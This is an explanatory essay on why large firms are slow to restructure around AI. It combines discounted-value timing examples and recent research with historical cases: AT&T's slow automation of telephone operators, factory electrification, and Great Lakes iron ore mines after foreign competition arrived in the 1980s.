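# Why large firms are slow to replace workers with AI, and what might force them to restructure

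## What restructuring around AI means, and why a firm might wait

A firm restructures around artificial intelligence (AI) when it changes its jobs, teams, processes and headcount to suit what AI systems can do, rather than adding an AI tool to existing jobs. The usual aim is labour substitution, in which an AI system does work that employees used to do, so the firm needs fewer of them for the same output. Large firms often buy the tools long before they change anything else. A well-run firm would choose some of that delay but probably not all of it, and it is hard to tell from outside which delays are justified.

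The delay matters most for incumbents, the firms already established in a market, whose staff, software and habits have developed together. New competitors, or entrants, have less to undo. Some recent entrants are AI-native, meaning their founders built the product or the way of working around AI from the start.

### Using AI, adopting it, restructuring around it

People use "AI adoption" to mean three things. An employee may draft letters with a chatbot, perhaps without telling anyone. A firm may officially adopt AI by buying a system and using it in a function such as customer support. Or a firm may restructure that function to run with fewer people.

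In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) surveyed American firms about these layers separately. Workers sometimes used AI where the firm had not adopted it, and the reverse also happened. Reductions in employment were rare, at 2%. Employment tended to fall where firms had deployed AI in business functions and invested in operations around it, but employees' own use of AI showed no such link once the researchers controlled for those two factors. This is a correlation, and firms that already meant to shrink may deploy AI most thoroughly. Still, it is the pattern one would expect if headcount changes when a firm reorganises but not when individuals save time.

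Saved time does not shrink the payroll by itself. Suppose AI saves each of ten claims handlers at an insurer two hours of an eight-hour day. The insurer still has ten handlers, each with some spare time. To run the office with eight, it has to reassign cases, change who may approve a payment, and agree with the next department on what it will receive and when. These changes are complementary, meaning each is worth more if the firm makes the others too. Reading claims faster gains little while approvals still wait for one supervisor. Central bank researchers Rice and Guerrini (2026) cite this kind of friction as one reason large gains in single-task experiments need not show up in firm-wide results.

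Layoff announcements are also a poor guide, because an employer can name AI as a reason for a layoff (an "AI-attributed job cut") even if no AI system does the work of the people it laid off.

### What the changeover costs

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that gives each task to employees or AI, depending on which costs less after an allowance for risk. For AI, that allowance covers unreliable output, rule breaches and reputational damage. If switching costs almost nothing, the firm gives the whole task to AI as soon as AI's risk-adjusted cost falls below the employee's.

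Real firms pay an adjustment cost: the redesign, the severance, and the output lost during the change. The lost output is easy to underrate because the firm is never billed for it. *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2012) centres its theory on this loss. A firm that brings in a new technology may have to cut production for a while, and it then forgoes the profit on every sale it loses or delays. A firm with high margins therefore loses more profit from the same interruption than a firm with low ones, which gives a profitable incumbent a sound reason to keep a system that already works.

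The best direct measurements come from factories. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. A one-standard-deviation increase in their index of AI use was associated with about 1.3% lower total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs). A second method, meant to isolate AI's causal effect, estimated a loss of roughly 44%, but only for businesses whose decision to adopt AI was sensitive to the statistical instrument. McElheran and colleagues warn against applying that figure to digitally advanced adopters. Early adopters that survived the initial productivity loss later grew faster on average.

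Older establishments suffered much of the damage, and about half of their productivity loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well before. So an incumbent that restructures also risks losing know-how, perhaps without realising it. The study is preliminary, and most of its data predate generative AI. An office has no assembly line to stop, but it also has fewer inventories to cushion a bad month.

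### The decision rule

A firm should restructure now if two conditions hold:

1. The present value of the savings, less the redesign cost and the profit lost during the changeover, is positive.
2. That sum is also larger than the value, in today's money, of doing it later.

The second condition matters most when technology is moving fast. "Present value" means the firm discounts future money. At 10% a year, $1.10 next year counts as $1 today. A saving of S a year for T years at discount rate r has a present value of S × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r. For five years at 10%, this is 3.79 times the annual saving.

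A hypothetical department employs 1,000 people at $80,000 each, for a payroll of $80 million. AI can do 40% of the work for $4 million a year. If the firm waits a year, AI will be able to do 60%, and redesigning the department will be cheaper because suppliers and consultants will have done it before.

| | Act now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll saved each year | $32m | $48m |
| Cost of AI each year | $4m | $4m |
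| Net saving each year | $28m | $44m |
| Five years of savings, valued at the start date | $106.1m | $166.8m |
| Redesign cost | $40m | $25m |
| Profit lost in the changeover | $30m | $30m |
| Net value at the start date | $36.1m | $111.8m |
| Net value today | $36.1m | $101.6m |

Acting now comfortably passes the first test but fails the second by about $65.5 million. The firm should therefore wait, unless the year's delay would cost it more than that in ways the table omits, such as lost customers.

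The table's assumptions favor waiting, though. It counts five years of savings from each plan's own start, so the late plan continues into a sixth year. If both plans must end after year five, perhaps because the firm expects to replace the whole arrangement by then, waiting is worth $76.8 million and its advantage shrinks to about $41 million.

The table also assumes that a firm that moves now stays at 40%. If it could go to 60% next year at no extra cost, acting now would be worth $82.2 million over the same five years, more than waiting. Acting now breaks even with waiting if the firm can get about 88% of that improvement. Much of the disagreement about timing is over how much of the improvement an early mover could get, which few firms can know in advance.

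*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, wait, or run a pilot, a limited trial that costs something and teaches the firm how to use AI in its own work. Faster expected progress makes AI more valuable, but it can make full deployment today less attractive relative to the alternatives, because a system installed early may capture little of the later improvement. In one illustration, the firm expects AI to become 1.8 times as capable as it is now. If the installed system captures a fifth of that improvement, deploying at once has a value of −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. If it captures four fifths, deploying at once has the highest value, 0.358. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI, chose the inputs to show the pattern and did not estimate them from real companies.

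Uncertainty adds to the case for delay. Dismissing 400 people is expensive to reverse, and a firm that waits can see next year's AI before deciding whether to do it. In the example, with both plans ending after year five, suppose next year brings either the whole improvement or none. Waiting is then the better bet if the chance of improvement is above about one in three.

Investors also seem to see the uncertainty. In *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied American corporate bonds from 2021 to 2024. They found that after ChatGPT's release, borrowing costs rose by nearly 0.08 percentage points, relative to similar firms, for each standard deviation increase in a workforce's exposure to generative AI. Exposed firms' share valuations rose over the same period. Gandhi and colleagues' explanation is that these firms had the option to restructure,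 but nobody yet knew how much it would cost or how likely it was to succeed. That uncertainty widened the spread of possible outcomes, which benefits shareholders and mostly hurts lenders. Fear of new competitors could also have raised borrowing costs, but it fits less easily with rising share valuations.

### How much better AI gets in a year

Whether the example holds depends on how much a year of progress is worth. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question, in January 2025, to 0.04 cents. The decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years after AI first reaches a given level. Other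 estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year for token prices at some performance levels.

A 13-fold fall in price is a weak reason for this department to wait. AI costs it only $4 million a year, so even a 13-fold cut would add less than $4 million to an annual saving of $28 million. A firm that had already restructured would also get the lower price, provided it paid by use. Falling prices favour delay only to the extent that they let AI do more of the department's work or make the redesign cheaper, and a benchmark price measures neither directly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists a November 2026 test of six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. The example's step from 40% to 60%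 is therefore an assumption about work that the price data support only indirectly.

### Rational delay and inertia

Organisational inertia is a firm's tendency to keep its structure and routines when a different arrangement would pay better. The department in the example shows no inertia in its first year of waiting, because waiting pays better than restructuring that year.

A year later the answer can change. AI now does 60% of the work, and suppose another year would bring 70% and a redesign cost of $20 million. With the same end date as before, acting now is worth $84.5 million and waiting another year is worth $72.1 million, because the department now gives up $44 million in savings for each further year it waits. If it still waits, the delay is no longer rational but a result of inertia, even though the department looks the same, with the same tools and the same 1,000 staff.

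A firm's behavior while it waits is better evidence of whether it has a plan. Tewari suggests asking what observable condition would lead the firm to deploy a pilot, and what condition would lead it to end one. The firm has a plan if it can answer and is learning things from its pilots that will still be useful after the current model is replaced. If it keeps running trials without such conditions, it may just be avoiding the decision. The test is imperfect because managers can write down a condition and then change it when it is time to decide.

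### How a shock can change the sum

A shock here means a sudden outside change that alters what a firm gains or loses by restructuring now. It can end a rational delay only if it makes restructuring now more attractive relative to restructuring later, and some shocks that sound decisive don't do that. The figures below compare both plans over the same five years, which makes waiting worth about $41 million more before any shock.

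**A firm has less profit to lose by reorganising in a slump**, because its sales are already low. If the changeover would cost $10 million in lost profit this year instead of $30 million, and demand will recover by next year, the advantage of waiting falls to about $21 million. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a second effect in a model of local service firms. A firm must pay salaries whether or not clients come, while its AI fees rise and fall with orders. A full team earns more on each dollar of sales, so it is worth its fixed cost in a busy market but not in a slow one. If the slump looks short, the firm still has a reason for caution, because rebuilding the team afterwards means recruiting, training and restoring routines.

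**Scarcer labour.** Lee (2026), in *Position*, points out that labour shortages and rising wages can drive investment in AI. But a lasting rise in pay also makes restructuring more valuable next year. If every salary in the example rises by a quarter, the value of acting now rises from $36.1 million to $66.5 million, but the advantage of waiting over acting now also grows slightly, to $45 million. Higher wages can therefore make restructuring worthwhile for a firm that would otherwise lose money on it, but they may not hurry a firm that is waiting for better AI. Vacancies the firm cannot fill are a stronger reason to act now, because work goes undone while it waits and it pays no severance for an empty post.

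**Customers who leave.** If entrants take business from firms that wait, the lost profit reduces the value of waiting. This includes only profit from customers the firm would have kept by restructuring sooner, since it would have lost the others anyway. Tewari's model takes this cost as given and leaves out how rivals respond to one another. Competition can also weaken the case for waiting by lowering margins. By the logic of Holmes and colleagues, a firm that earns less on each sale has less to lose if restructuring interrupts its business.

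**Cheaper redesign** would remove a firm's reason to wait for the cost to fall. If redesign cost $25 million today, the advantage of waiting over restructuring now would drop to about $26 million. With the slump as well, it would drop below $6 million, and a modest loss of customers would then be enough to make restructuring now the better choice.

**Someone else deciding.** A new owner or chief executive can change whose losses count without changing any figure in the table. A middle manager may lose standing by cutting the unit they run, a loss that doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. Replacing the decision-maker can therefore break inertia, but if the figures are the same, a firm that was right to wait still is.

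## 1889 to 1978: why AT&T took most of a century to automate its operators

By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and telephone operators made up more than half of its workforce. Most were young women. Their main task was call switching, connecting two telephones by plugging wires into a switchboard. An inventor produced a machine for this in 1889. AT&T introduced its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange to automatic switching in 1978.

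Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to explain the delay. AT&T is a good test case because several common reasons for slow adoption don't apply. It had access to capital, knew about the machines, and made its own equipment.

### From Kansas City to Santa Catalina

The inventor was Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City who allegedly suspected the local operator, a competitor's wife, of redirecting his calls. In the system developed from his invention, the caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses to the exchange, the local office where subscribers' lines met. The pulses moved a series of selectors to complete a circuit between the two telephones.

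After AT&T's original patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies entered the market. A handful installed Strowger's system before AT&T did, especially in small rural exchanges where it was hard to offer manual service around the clock. In 1904, AT&T's engineers extensively tested and observed independents' installations in Chicago, Dayton, Grand Rapids and elsewhere. AT&T gained more experience by buying independents that already had the equipment. Its own trials in the early 1900s were discouraging, with no significant savings and no better service than operators gave.

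From 1907 AT&T tested automatic switching almost continuously. The machines took about another decade to match operators on connection times and error rates. In 1917 the company advised its regional subsidiaries, which decided when to convert each exchange, to adopt automatic switching in large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators. AT&T seems to have had a plan, since it measured the factors that would decide whether to automate and acted when the results changed.

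AT&T put its first dial telephones into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32% of the Bell System (AT&T and its subsidiaries) by 1930 and 60% by 1940, despite a slowdown after the Depression began. Wartime limits on copper then nearly halted new installations. The last changeover to dial came in June 1978 on Santa Catalina Island, California, home to about 2,000 people.

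AT&T took thirty years to begin automating its operators' work and almost sixty more to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the first delay to the links between switching and the rest of the business, and most of the second to the economics of small towns.

### What depended on the operator

An operator who took incoming calls could handle 200 to 300 an hour at peak times. She asked the caller for a number and often passed the call to a second operator, who rang the destination. She also monitored the call, recorded how long it lasted and wrote the billing ticket. She helped if the caller was confused or the line failed. To replace her on local calls, a company had to find another way to do each of these tasks.

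Telephone numbers were a less obvious problem. In a city with several exchanges, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but callers could not enter a name on a dial that had only numerals. AT&T put letters beside the numerals so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service in these cities may have been impossible without this change. Towns with one exchange did not have this problem, which may be part of the reason small independents found the machines easier to use.

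AT&T then had to issue new numbers, directories and handsets, and teach people to dial. It used newspaper and radio announcements, cinema previews and in-person demonstrations. Some customers resented doing work that operators used to do for them.

To automate an exchange, AT&T had to rewire the equipment and sometimes put up a new building. It needed maintenance staff, as well as temporary operators for the months before the change. Automated exchanges had to pass calls to ones that still used operators, so engineers developed semi-mechanical switchboards to connect the two. Accountants had to adjust to lower spending on wages and higher spending on equipment, while regulators had to approve any change in prices. The job losses led to newspaper coverage and eventually to hearings in Congress.

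After years of planning and installation, the last step took a few minutes. Technicians cut the wires to the manual switchboards, usually at midnight on a Saturday, and connected them to the machines.

In Feigenbaum and Gross's view, the harder problem was that switching was connected to other parts of the business, such as the numbering system, which no operator controlled. They reject the simpler explanation that operators did several tasks and AT&T could automate only one, because AT&T did eventually hand monitoring and billing to other workers.

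### Why a good change can lose money on its own

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts did much to develop the theory of complementarity. An invented example shows why it matters. Suppose an exchange is considering two changes, installing automatic switches and issuing new numbers with dial handsets. The table shows how each combination would change annual profit.

| | Old numbers and handsets | New numbers and dial handsets |
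|---|---|---|
| **Manual switchboard** | $0 | −$20,000 |
| **Automatic switches** | −$40,000 | +$90,000 |

Switches alone lose money because customers cannot dial, and handsets alone lose money because the dial has nothing to operate. The two changes are complementary because adding the switches gains $110,000 with the handsets in place but loses $40,000 without them.

A manager who tried either change separately would correctly find that it lost money, and might reject both. The number of possible combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no change, so ten changes have 1,024. A firm that keeps only what improves results at each step may never reach the profitable combination. Often no single department has the authority to make all the changes. Milgrom and Roberts similarly argued in *Complementarities and Systems* (1994) that an observer cannot properly understand the features of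 the Japanese economy one at a time.

Feigenbaum and Gross extend this to a firm in which one task affects all the others. They call it an "integral task". Their firm makes a product through *n* activities, each of which needs its own task and the integral one. The firm can do any task manually or pay a one-off cost, θ, to automate it. The cost of activity *i*, per unit of output, is

1 − (α/2)(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β × [1 if γ₀ = γᵢ, otherwise 0]

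Here γ₀ is 1 if the firm has automated the integral task and 0 if it hasn't, and γᵢ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. Automating either task saves α/2. The firm also saves β when both tasks are manual or both are automated. The cost of the whole product is the sum of the activities' costs multiplied by *n*, on the assumption that a business with more activities is harder to run.

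The following figures are illustrative, with ten activities, α = 0.2 and β = 0.15.

| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity | Cost per unit of product | One-off investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 85 | 0 |
| The integral task only | 0.90 | 90 | 1 |
| Everything | 0.65 | 65 | 11 |

Automating only the integral task raises costs, because the machine saves 0.10 on each activity but the firm loses the 0.15 it gained from having its tasks fit together. Costs rise whenever β is greater than α/2, and the firm would then refuse the machine even if it were free.

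Automating everything saves 20 per unit but requires eleven investments. If each costs 1,000 and output stays the same, the firm has to sell 550 units to break even, so a firm that sells fewer should stay manual. A better machine lowers that threshold to about 367 units if α rises to 0.3. In the model, a firm may sensibly change nothing for years and then automate everything once its market has grown or the technology has improved.

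The pattern fits AT&T, but Feigenbaum and Gross did not estimate β for the company, so the model shows only that this mechanism could have caused the delay, not how much of the delay it caused. The model also simplifies what AT&T had to do. In the model, the firm automates the other tasks as well, whereas AT&T mostly adapted them, and clerks still handled bills. The firm in the model also knows from the start which changes it needs, while AT&T spent years discovering them, which is a separate reason for delay.

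### What happened in cities that changed over

If automation required a wider reorganisation, the rest of the workforce should have changed too. Feigenbaum and Gross tested this by searching more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates of local changeovers and combining them with census records from 1910 to 1940. They compared telephone employment before and after each changeover with employment in cities that had not yet changed over. Their main sample was 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had changed over by the 1940 census. The table converts their estimates from logarithms to percentages.

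| Telephone workers in the city | Estimated effect of changing to dial |
|---|---|
| Female operators | −36% |
| Female operators aged 16 to 25 | −41% |
| Female operators aged 26 and over | −28% |
| Female clerks | +11% |
| Male electricians | −10% |
| Male electrical engineers | +14% |
| Male mechanics | +7% |
| Managers | +9% |
| All telephone workers | −23% |

Feigenbaum and Gross say the number of operators fell by nearly 50%, but their coefficient of −0.443 implies a fall of about 36%. Both figures are well below the 70 to 80% that the engineers had expected, though the comparison is rough because that forecast accompanied a plan for large cities. Many operators remained because dial exchanges still needed them for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. Those who stayed were older on average, which is consistent with the remaining work being harder.

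The growth in clerks, mechanics and engineers supports the claim that AT&T reorganised the work around the machine. The number of managers also rose slightly while the workforce shrank. One supervisor could watch a whole row of operators doing similar work, and there were fewer such rows. But these changes were modest and started from small numbers. The census doesn't cover buildings, prices or numbering, so the evidence for a complete redesign comes mainly from the company's records.

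Nationally, much of the labour substitution came from telephone companies not hiring operators they would otherwise have needed, so it did not show up as a fall in total employment. American telephone companies employed about 171,000 women in 1917 and 203,000 in 1937, while the number of calls they handled rose by 54%.

AT&T's accounts did not include the harm to the women who lost their jobs. In a companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) found that women working as operators when automation arrived were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working a decade later. Overall employment did not fall among later groups of young women, because clerical and service jobs grew.

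### Why small towns waited

Once AT&T had a working system, it could repeat the procedure from city to city, but it left small towns until last because the savings there were much smaller.

A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have just over a billion. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching rises roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. On that assumption, a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much by automating. Consistent with this, larger cities generally began automating earlier. Of the 50 largest cities in the sample in 1910, 98% had at least begun to change over by 1940. The share was 79% for the next 50, 31% for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest. As 43.5% of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940, many exchanges were among the last to automate.

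The square is probably too steep, though. Operators handled the calls people actually made, and the industry's totals work out at about 2,140 calls per telephone in 1902 and 1,730 in 1937. Labour per call also fell nationally before AT&T began automating, from 15.5 employees per million calls in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917. The argument is more convincing for individual calls in big cities, where an operator had more switchboard positions to reach and more exchange names to learn, and had to route calls through more intermediate lines. The conclusion about small towns requires only that large cities gained disproportionately.

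According to company records, AT&T automated because manual service was complex, suitable operators were scarce, and wages were rising. AT&T's own growth was partly responsible for the shortage and the higher wages. In a 1930 memorandum, the company warned that, at the current rate, it would need most of the eligible young women within a few years. It had narrowed that pool itself by hiring only women who met strict demographic and behavioural criteria.

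Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that AT&T automated sooner where young women's employment rates were higher, or that those rates had been changing before a changeover. But the share of employed young women who worked as operators had been rising fast. Employment rates are a crude measure of scarcity for such a selective employer, but the case provides little evidence that a general labour shortage made AT&T act. The pressure seems to have built over years as the network grew, without a sudden outside shock.

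### Whether monopoly explains the delay

A 1913 settlement with the Department of Justice effectively made AT&T a regulated monopoly. A simpler explanation for the delay might therefore be that AT&T had no competitors pushing it to automate and, because regulators limited its profits, no reward for cutting costs.

Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation gave AT&T reasons to invest. Regulators limited the company's return on capital, so it could use spending on new equipment to justify higher prices, and newspapers often reported price rises alongside changeovers. If regulators fixed its margins, AT&T could increase profits only by carrying more calls, and manual switchboards limited that growth. As a monopoly, it also had more customers to spread the cost across. Feigenbaum and Gross compare this with research on cement plants, which were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns where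 they faced more competition, apparently because each plant sold less and had more trouble recovering the investment.

They also note that Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia's transition lasted from 1912 to 1991. This is good evidence that American regulation doesn't explain AT&T's slowness, but much weaker evidence about the role of competition, because state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries.

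AT&T's share of American telephones fell from 56% in 1902 to 51% in 1907, then rose to 66% by 1922 and 79% by 1932. The company therefore tested and rejected automatic switching when competition was strongest, and adopted it after competition had weakened. Competition was evidently not enough to make AT&T automate while the machines offered no saving. But the machines were also worse in those early years, so the timing can't show how much faster AT&T would have moved after 1917 if it had faced competition. Feigenbaum and Gross accept that they can't settle this without a comparable firm that did. Monopoly may well have added years to the second delay in particular.

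### Factories and the electric motor

American factories were replacing steam with electricity over much of the same period. The economic historian Paul David made electrification a standard comparison for computers in 1990, when economists were asking why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Unlike AT&T, factories could gain a little from installing the new technology without reorganising.

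Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories moved from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, which turned all day even when few machines were in use. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. Later, under "group drive", each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Under "unit drive", each machine had its own motor, so managers could place the machine wherever the work required.

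Factories gained more from electricity through higher output than through savings on power. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power was usually only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production. An engineering professor who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These estimates came from firms that had chosen the system, so they may be too high, but even half that gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

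Most factories took decades to adopt electric power and reorganize around it. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899 and 25% in 1909. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, electricity's share then rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. They attribute the slow start largely to the fact that it was unprofitable to replace old factories that were still serviceable. In the 1920s, when investment was high, firms built new plants with unit drive, often on a single storey, and arranged the machines in the order of production. At least one shoe factory in Maine was still using electric motors to turn its old line shafts in 1962.

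Productivity growth followed the redesign more closely than the first motors. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth was faster than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright credit cheaper power and higher wages as well as factory layout. Utilities had begun to sell power for less, and hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, following the end of mass immigration from Europe. The three changes overlapped so closely that nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed.

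A firm that could add a motor to its old shafts, as a firm today can add an AI tool to existing jobs, faced a different danger from AT&T's. It could adopt the technology, measure a small saving and conclude that the technology could save no more.

### Why firms find their own structure hard to change

Firms often don't know what all their options are worth, though the complementarity models assume they do. One reason is that their knowledge is suited to the way they already work. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components fit together. A firm builds the second kind into its departments, its communication channels and what its people habitually pay attention to. When an innovation changes how the components fit together but leaves the components mostly the same, that knowledge loses its value,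 and people inside the firm may not notice because the components look familiar. Henderson and Clark found that established makers of photolithographic alignment equipment, which is used to manufacture semiconductors, struggled with several such innovations.

This account only partly fits AT&T. The company's engineers knew the limits of manual switching by the 1900s and watched automatic switching closely. The account does help explain the changes needed around the machine. AT&T had always relied on operators to understand spoken exchange names, so it had no reason to think of the names as a technical problem until it tried to remove the operators.

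In their 1982 theory of how firms evolve, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that much of a firm's knowledge lies in its routines, the regular patterns by which people work together. Each person knows their own part and which signals to respond to. An operator who received a call from a colleague knew what to do with it without understanding the accounts department. The firm keeps this knowledge by repeating the routine, so it doesn't need a full written description and often doesn't have one. This makes a routine efficient to run but hard to redesign, because the redesigners first have to find out what it does. Routines can also settle disputes over who does what, and changing them can reopen those disputes.

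The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that competition may favour firms as rigid as this. Customers, investors and employees prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for their actions. To do that, an organisation has to reproduce much the same structure every day, and the features that let it do so also make it hard to change. Reorganising is dangerous even when the new structure would be better, because for a time the firm loses the reliability that kept it in business and faces some of the risks of a new firm.

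Hannan and Freeman call a firm inert if it reorganises more slowly than its surroundings change. The same structure can be an advantage in a stable market and fatal in a fast-changing one. Their argument is about which firms survive among many, so it applies less to AT&T because, by the time the company automated, few competitors could have replaced it.

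## 1980 to 2010: what new competitors made established firms do

Around 1980, firms in several industries began to lose the kind of protection from rivals that AT&T had had. Economists have since tracked these firms through census and company records. Some reorganised, while others shrank or closed as newer rivals did the work differently. Either outcome can raise an industry's average productivity by the same amount, so researchers have spent most of their effort distinguishing the two.

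### What an incumbent gains by moving first

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because profit from a new method would partly replace profit the monopolist already earns from the old one. Economists call this the replacement effect. Arrow was writing about invention, but the logic also applies to adopting someone else's invention. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year and would earn 120 with the new method. It would gain only 20, so if changing over costs the equivalent of 30 a year, it keeps the old method. Holmes and colleagues' theory centres on the profit a firm loses during a changeover. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen treat this loss as another form of Arrow's effect in *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2015).

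Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the calculation changes if another firm might adopt the method first. Suppose an entrant that did so would earn 60 and leave the incumbent with 40. The incumbent should now compare that 40 with the 120 it would earn by adopting first and remaining a monopolist, which makes pre-empting the entrant worth 80. The entrant would pay at most 60 for an exclusive right to the method, so the incumbent would outbid it. This happens because two competing firms usually earn less in total (100 here) than one monopolist (120).

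The reply only works if adopting the method keeps the entrant out, as a patent can. A better way of organising work usually can't keep entrants out, and neither can an AI model that any startup can rent. If the entrant comes anyway, and each firm then earns 50 with the new method, the incumbent gains only 10 by adopting it.

| What the incumbent expects | Profit with the old method | Profit with the new method | Gain from adopting |
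|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| An entrant, unless the incumbent adopts first | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| An entrant whatever the incumbent does | 40 | 50 | 10 |

With a changeover cost of 30, the incumbent adopts only if doing so would keep the entrant out. Competition can therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive to change, and theory alone doesn't determine which.

If the incumbent believes an entrant will arrive with probability *p* unless it adopts, its expected gain from adopting is 20 + 60*p*, which exceeds 30 once *p* is above one in six. A fairly modest threat is therefore enough to justify adopting, provided the incumbent notices it.

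### Why a firm might not notice

Clayton Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma* offers a reason why well-run firms underestimate that probability. A disruptive innovation, as Christensen defines it, starts out worse than the established product by most customers' standards, but cheaper or more convenient. It therefore sells first to people the incumbent doesn't much want, or to people who bought nothing before. The entrant then improves it until the incumbent's main customers find it good enough.

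Christensen describes diligent, well-informed managers who listen to their best customers and put money where margins are highest. To them, giving up the bottom of the market can look like progress. If a firm has sales of 50 at a 30% margin and 50 at a 10% margin, abandoning the low-margin business raises its average margin from 20% to 30%, although its total profit falls from 20 to 15. Christensen's main evidence came from makers of computer disk drives. Established firms often built early versions of the next, smaller drive, then shelved them because their existing customers didn't want them.

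The theory is easier to apply in hindsight, because many cheap, inferior products never improve. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked industry experts about 77 of Christensen's examples and reported in 2015 that only seven fitted all the main elements of the theory. It seems safer to treat the theory as describing one way incumbents can misjudge a rival than as a general law.

### Iron ore: the same mines, run differently

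The clearest case of incumbents changing themselves comes from iron ore mines around the Great Lakes. For nearly a century they supplied the region's steelmakers without foreign competition, because ore is cheap at the mine and expensive to ship. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, shows how much protection distance gave them. A Brazilian producer would send ore to Chicago instead of Europe only if the Chicago price was higher than

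price in Europe + (freight to Chicago − freight to Europe)

With 1994 figures, that is $38.03 + ($24.35 − $6.50), or $55.88 a ton. Local mines could charge 47% more than the European price before Brazilian ore became worth shipping.

In the early 1980s steel production collapsed in both Europe and the United States. Brazil's price for ore bound for Europe, before freight, fell by more than a quarter between 1982 and 1984, and the ceiling on the Chicago price fell with it. By one industry estimate, Brazilian pellets (a processed form of ore) would have cost over 20% more than local ones in Chicago in the late 1970s and over 20% less a few years later. Minnesota's pellet output halved between 1980 and 1982. Owners mothballed a quarter of the state's mines and temporarily shut the rest while they considered closing them for good.

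Output per hour barely changed in the 1970s. By 1987 it had more than doubled from its 1980 level in Minnesota's mines, and Canadian mines did about as well. Schmitz split Minnesota's gain into improvement within mines that stayed open, shifts of work between mines, and closures. Improvement within mines that stayed open accounts for at least 73% of the growth from 1980 to any later year, and closures account for at most 7%.

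It came mainly from changes in who could do which job. New machinery contributed little, and investment relative to output was at a record low. Before the crisis, machine operators were not supposed to replace a fuse or tighten a bolt on their own machines, or even help the repair worker who came to do it. Repair staff had close to 30 job classifications, so a welder might wait for a pipefitter to do something the welder could have done. Meanwhile the machine produced nothing, and furnaces elsewhere in the mine kept burning fuel at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit.

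After the crisis, the mines restructured with almost no new tools. Operators took on simple repairs, and some mines cut the number of repair classifications to the low single digits. Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, estimated that it needed two fewer repair workers for every five operators it allowed to look after their own machines. Repair work there fell from about half of total hours to just over a quarter. Employment at the mine fell by half, but output returned to its earlier level.

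These changes were profitable, so it is odd that nobody had made them before. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013) models the earlier arrangement as companies and unions dividing the surplus between them. But Schmitz doubts that workers were simply taking their share as easy hours, because the rules also idled the machines, which wasted money the two sides could have split. Schmitz suggests, but does not test, that they couldn't agree on how to divide the gains or couldn't trust each other to honour a deal. When closure became a prospect, both sides stood to lose far more if they failed to agree.

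A new local competitor had not had the same effect. Inland Steel opened a mine in Minnesota in the late 1970s, but it had essentially the same union contract and paid the same taxes as its neighbours. It could not produce much more cheaply than they did, so the older mines had little reason to change.

International comparisons support the view that competition mattered. *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, by Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez, compares countries' iron-ore mines when steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but hardly at all around the Pacific. Productivity rose sharply in countries whose mines came under severe pressure, but changed little in Australia and Brazil, whose mines did not.

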